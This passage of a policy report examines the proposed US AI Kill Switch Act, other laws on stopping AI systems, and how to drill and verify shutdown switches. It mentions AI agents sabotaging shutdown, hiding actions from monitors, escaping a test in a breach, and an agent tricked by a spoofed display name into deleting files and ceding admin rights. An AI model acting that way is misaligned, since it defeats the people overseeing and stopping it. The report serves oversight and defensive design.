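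Perez found that the Act doesn't define a safe state, require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped, or settle who may restart it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would give the federal government power over AI systems that are already running. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the bill was still in committee and Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends.

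According to the text Lieu posted, the bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup.

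The department could order a proportionate response once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage also counts. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance, for example by inspection. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would have no direct access to the company's servers. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

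Perez notes that the bill responds to completed incidents rather than imminent harm. But an agent that hides from its monitor has already met the bill's condition, even if it hasn't yet hurt anyone, so this limitation matters less than it may seem.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is a more awkward gap. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, but it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it.

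### Other laws and proposals

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those provide a way to halt a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, the authorities can require that a system be suspended after a serious incident.

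In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The state now requires large developers to report serious incidents, as New York will from January 2027, but neither law lets officials interrupt a model. California's executive order of September 2026 asks for advice on emergency shutoffs and on independent checks that they work. The UK has rejected a kill-switch amendment.

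### What courts and contracts can do

Someone harmed by another company's agent can ask a court to order it stopped. Courts have long experience with such orders, and Perez's survey of the cases suggests three difficulties.

A court order to stop an AI system binds the parties it names, who may not control every server or copy involved. Its wording can also limit its effect. A US court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and restricted where they could appear. The court held Apple in contempt, and the Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an order. If a court ordered a company to switch off a particular invoice agent, the company might start the same model under another name. An order forbidding any payment without human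 approval would be harder to evade.

The third difficulty is proving that a company has complied. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. People can copy a model's weights quickly, so an outsider can't readily confirm such a deletion. The order therefore relied on a sworn statement from the company.

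Contracts can stop the use of a model faster than courts can. Under California's AI Transparency Act, if a customer modifies a licensed model so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must then stop using the model, and state or local government lawyers can sue to enforce this. A similar rule could make a developer withdraw a model from any operator that disabled the model's stop mechanism.

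Perez found no law that obliges the firms behind a single agent to help one another stop it. A participant in the joint effort against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, later recalled that the groups involved likewise couldn't force anyone to do anything, because members would have quit. The invoice company should therefore agree in advance with its developer, cloud provider and bank who will act on a stop order, how quickly, and who will confirm the result.

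### The case for a mandatory switch

Lieu argues that companies need a way to stop AI, and the government needs clear authority to order a stop, because AI now takes actions as well as answering questions (statement quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

Perez provides some evidence for this from 1,213 incidents in a public database of AI harms. Two AI models classified each incident separately, and Perez settled the hardest disagreements. In 972 cases (80%), nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either the technology or the legal authority was missing. Usually the authority was missing, but in 30 of the 35 cases with agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, it was the technology, which a duty to build the switch addresses.

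This evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. The two AI models gave the same answer on whether a stop was possible for only 60% of incidents. Only six of the 30 agentic cases without the technology involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

A better argument for such a law may be that governments will stop AI systems even without one. In June, the Commerce Department did so using export controls, and published neither its order nor a specific security finding. The Kill Switch Act would at least name who decides, set conditions for an order, require a report to Congress and allow an appeal.

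### Objections and replies

An order to the developer can't stop a stolen copy or a model that other people run themselves. Reason quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, as saying it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. Perez proposes letting governments also give emergency orders to cloud providers and model-hosting services. No law yet allows this. Such orders would stop many more copies, though not one on a hidden machine. For a fault in a widely used commercial service, stopping the developer's own servers might be enough.

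A stop can also harm people who depend on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. Graded measures would help, since suspending one faulty pattern of use does not interrupt service for other customers. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Under the bill, the department only has to consider requiring a backup.

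Attackers may try to use the stop switch or disable it. Perez describes an agent that deleted its own files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. The safeguard is to have something other than the agent check who sent a stop order, and to give the stop channel no other powers. An attacker who got into the channel could then interrupt payments but not redirect them.

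Officials could misuse the power too. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and defying the order for those five days could cost $100 million. The company could go to a federal appeals court, but the order would have no expiry date. Even a successful challenge may not end the restriction. In 2010, a judge blocked a US moratorium on deepwater drilling. The government replaced it with another to the same effect, and an appeals court ruled that this was not contempt. Perez recommends that every stop order state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, and lapse after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary.

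Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop trying to do better. This criticism is fair when nobody has tested the switch, and requiring tests is the best way to address it.

### How to test a switch

A switch can develop a fault without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Suppose this happens once every two years on average, and only a drill reveals it. If drills take place every *D* days and faults occur at a rate of λ a day, the switch is out of order for this share of the time:

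1 − (1 − exp(−λ*D*)) / (λ*D*)

That is about 21% with yearly drills and about 2% with monthly drills. The formula assumes that a drill finds every fault and that engineers repair it immediately.

Each drill should also measure the delay from the first alarm to the last payment that leaves the bank. The company should report the slowest time as well as the average, because the slowest stops do the most damage. After 59 drills, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions would take no longer than the slowest of the 59. Running that many is practical because most of the drills can use a single test agent.

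A drill also has to cover every running copy. The company can compare its list of agents with other records, such as cloud bills and the bank's record of which passwords were used to send payments. A tester can also start a few unlisted copies, with no access to real money, and see whether the company finds them.

Some drills should begin with a part already broken. If the tester disconnects the monitor, the breaker should fail closed, as Control Room does, and stop the agent. If the tester disables the main switch, staff should still be able to freeze payments at the bank.

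When the company tests a stop, it should also check an hour later that no scheduled task has restarted the agent, because a stopped system can start again. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The train was held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and the firefighters who put it out shut the engine down. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A check made just after the engine was shut down would have found the train still stationary.

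Outsiders can judge a switch only if the company publishes its results, including failed drills, real trips and false ones. The number of drills matters, because a switch that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. An outside tester should choose when the drills happen and what is broken at the start of each, since a company that sets its own test may choose an easy one.

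Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies and publish what they find, which could include such tests. Connecticut will run a voluntary trial of independent verification organisations from 2027 to 2030. The two main legal texts contain few of these checks:

| Check | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Kill Switch Act, not yet law |
|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping | Required | Required |
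| Scheduled drills of the stop | Not required | Not required |
| Limit on delay | None for the stop button; up to 15 working days for a recall | "As soon as practicable" after an order |
| Proof that every copy has stopped | Not required | Not required for copies outside the company's control |
| Tests with the monitor or switch disabled | Not required | Not required |
| Public record of real and false trips | Not required | Not required; Congress gets a report on each government order |
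| Outside check | Authorities can evaluate a risky system but needn't test its stop | The department must verify compliance after an order |

The department would also have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could recommend drills. But the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from disclosure laws, so the public might never see the results of those drills.

The bill also doesn't count a technical defect in a switch as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. In the earlier example with monthly drills, taking the full 30 days for each repair would raise the share of time the switch is out of order from 2% to about 6%. A company that ran no drills might not discover the defect until the government ordered a stop.
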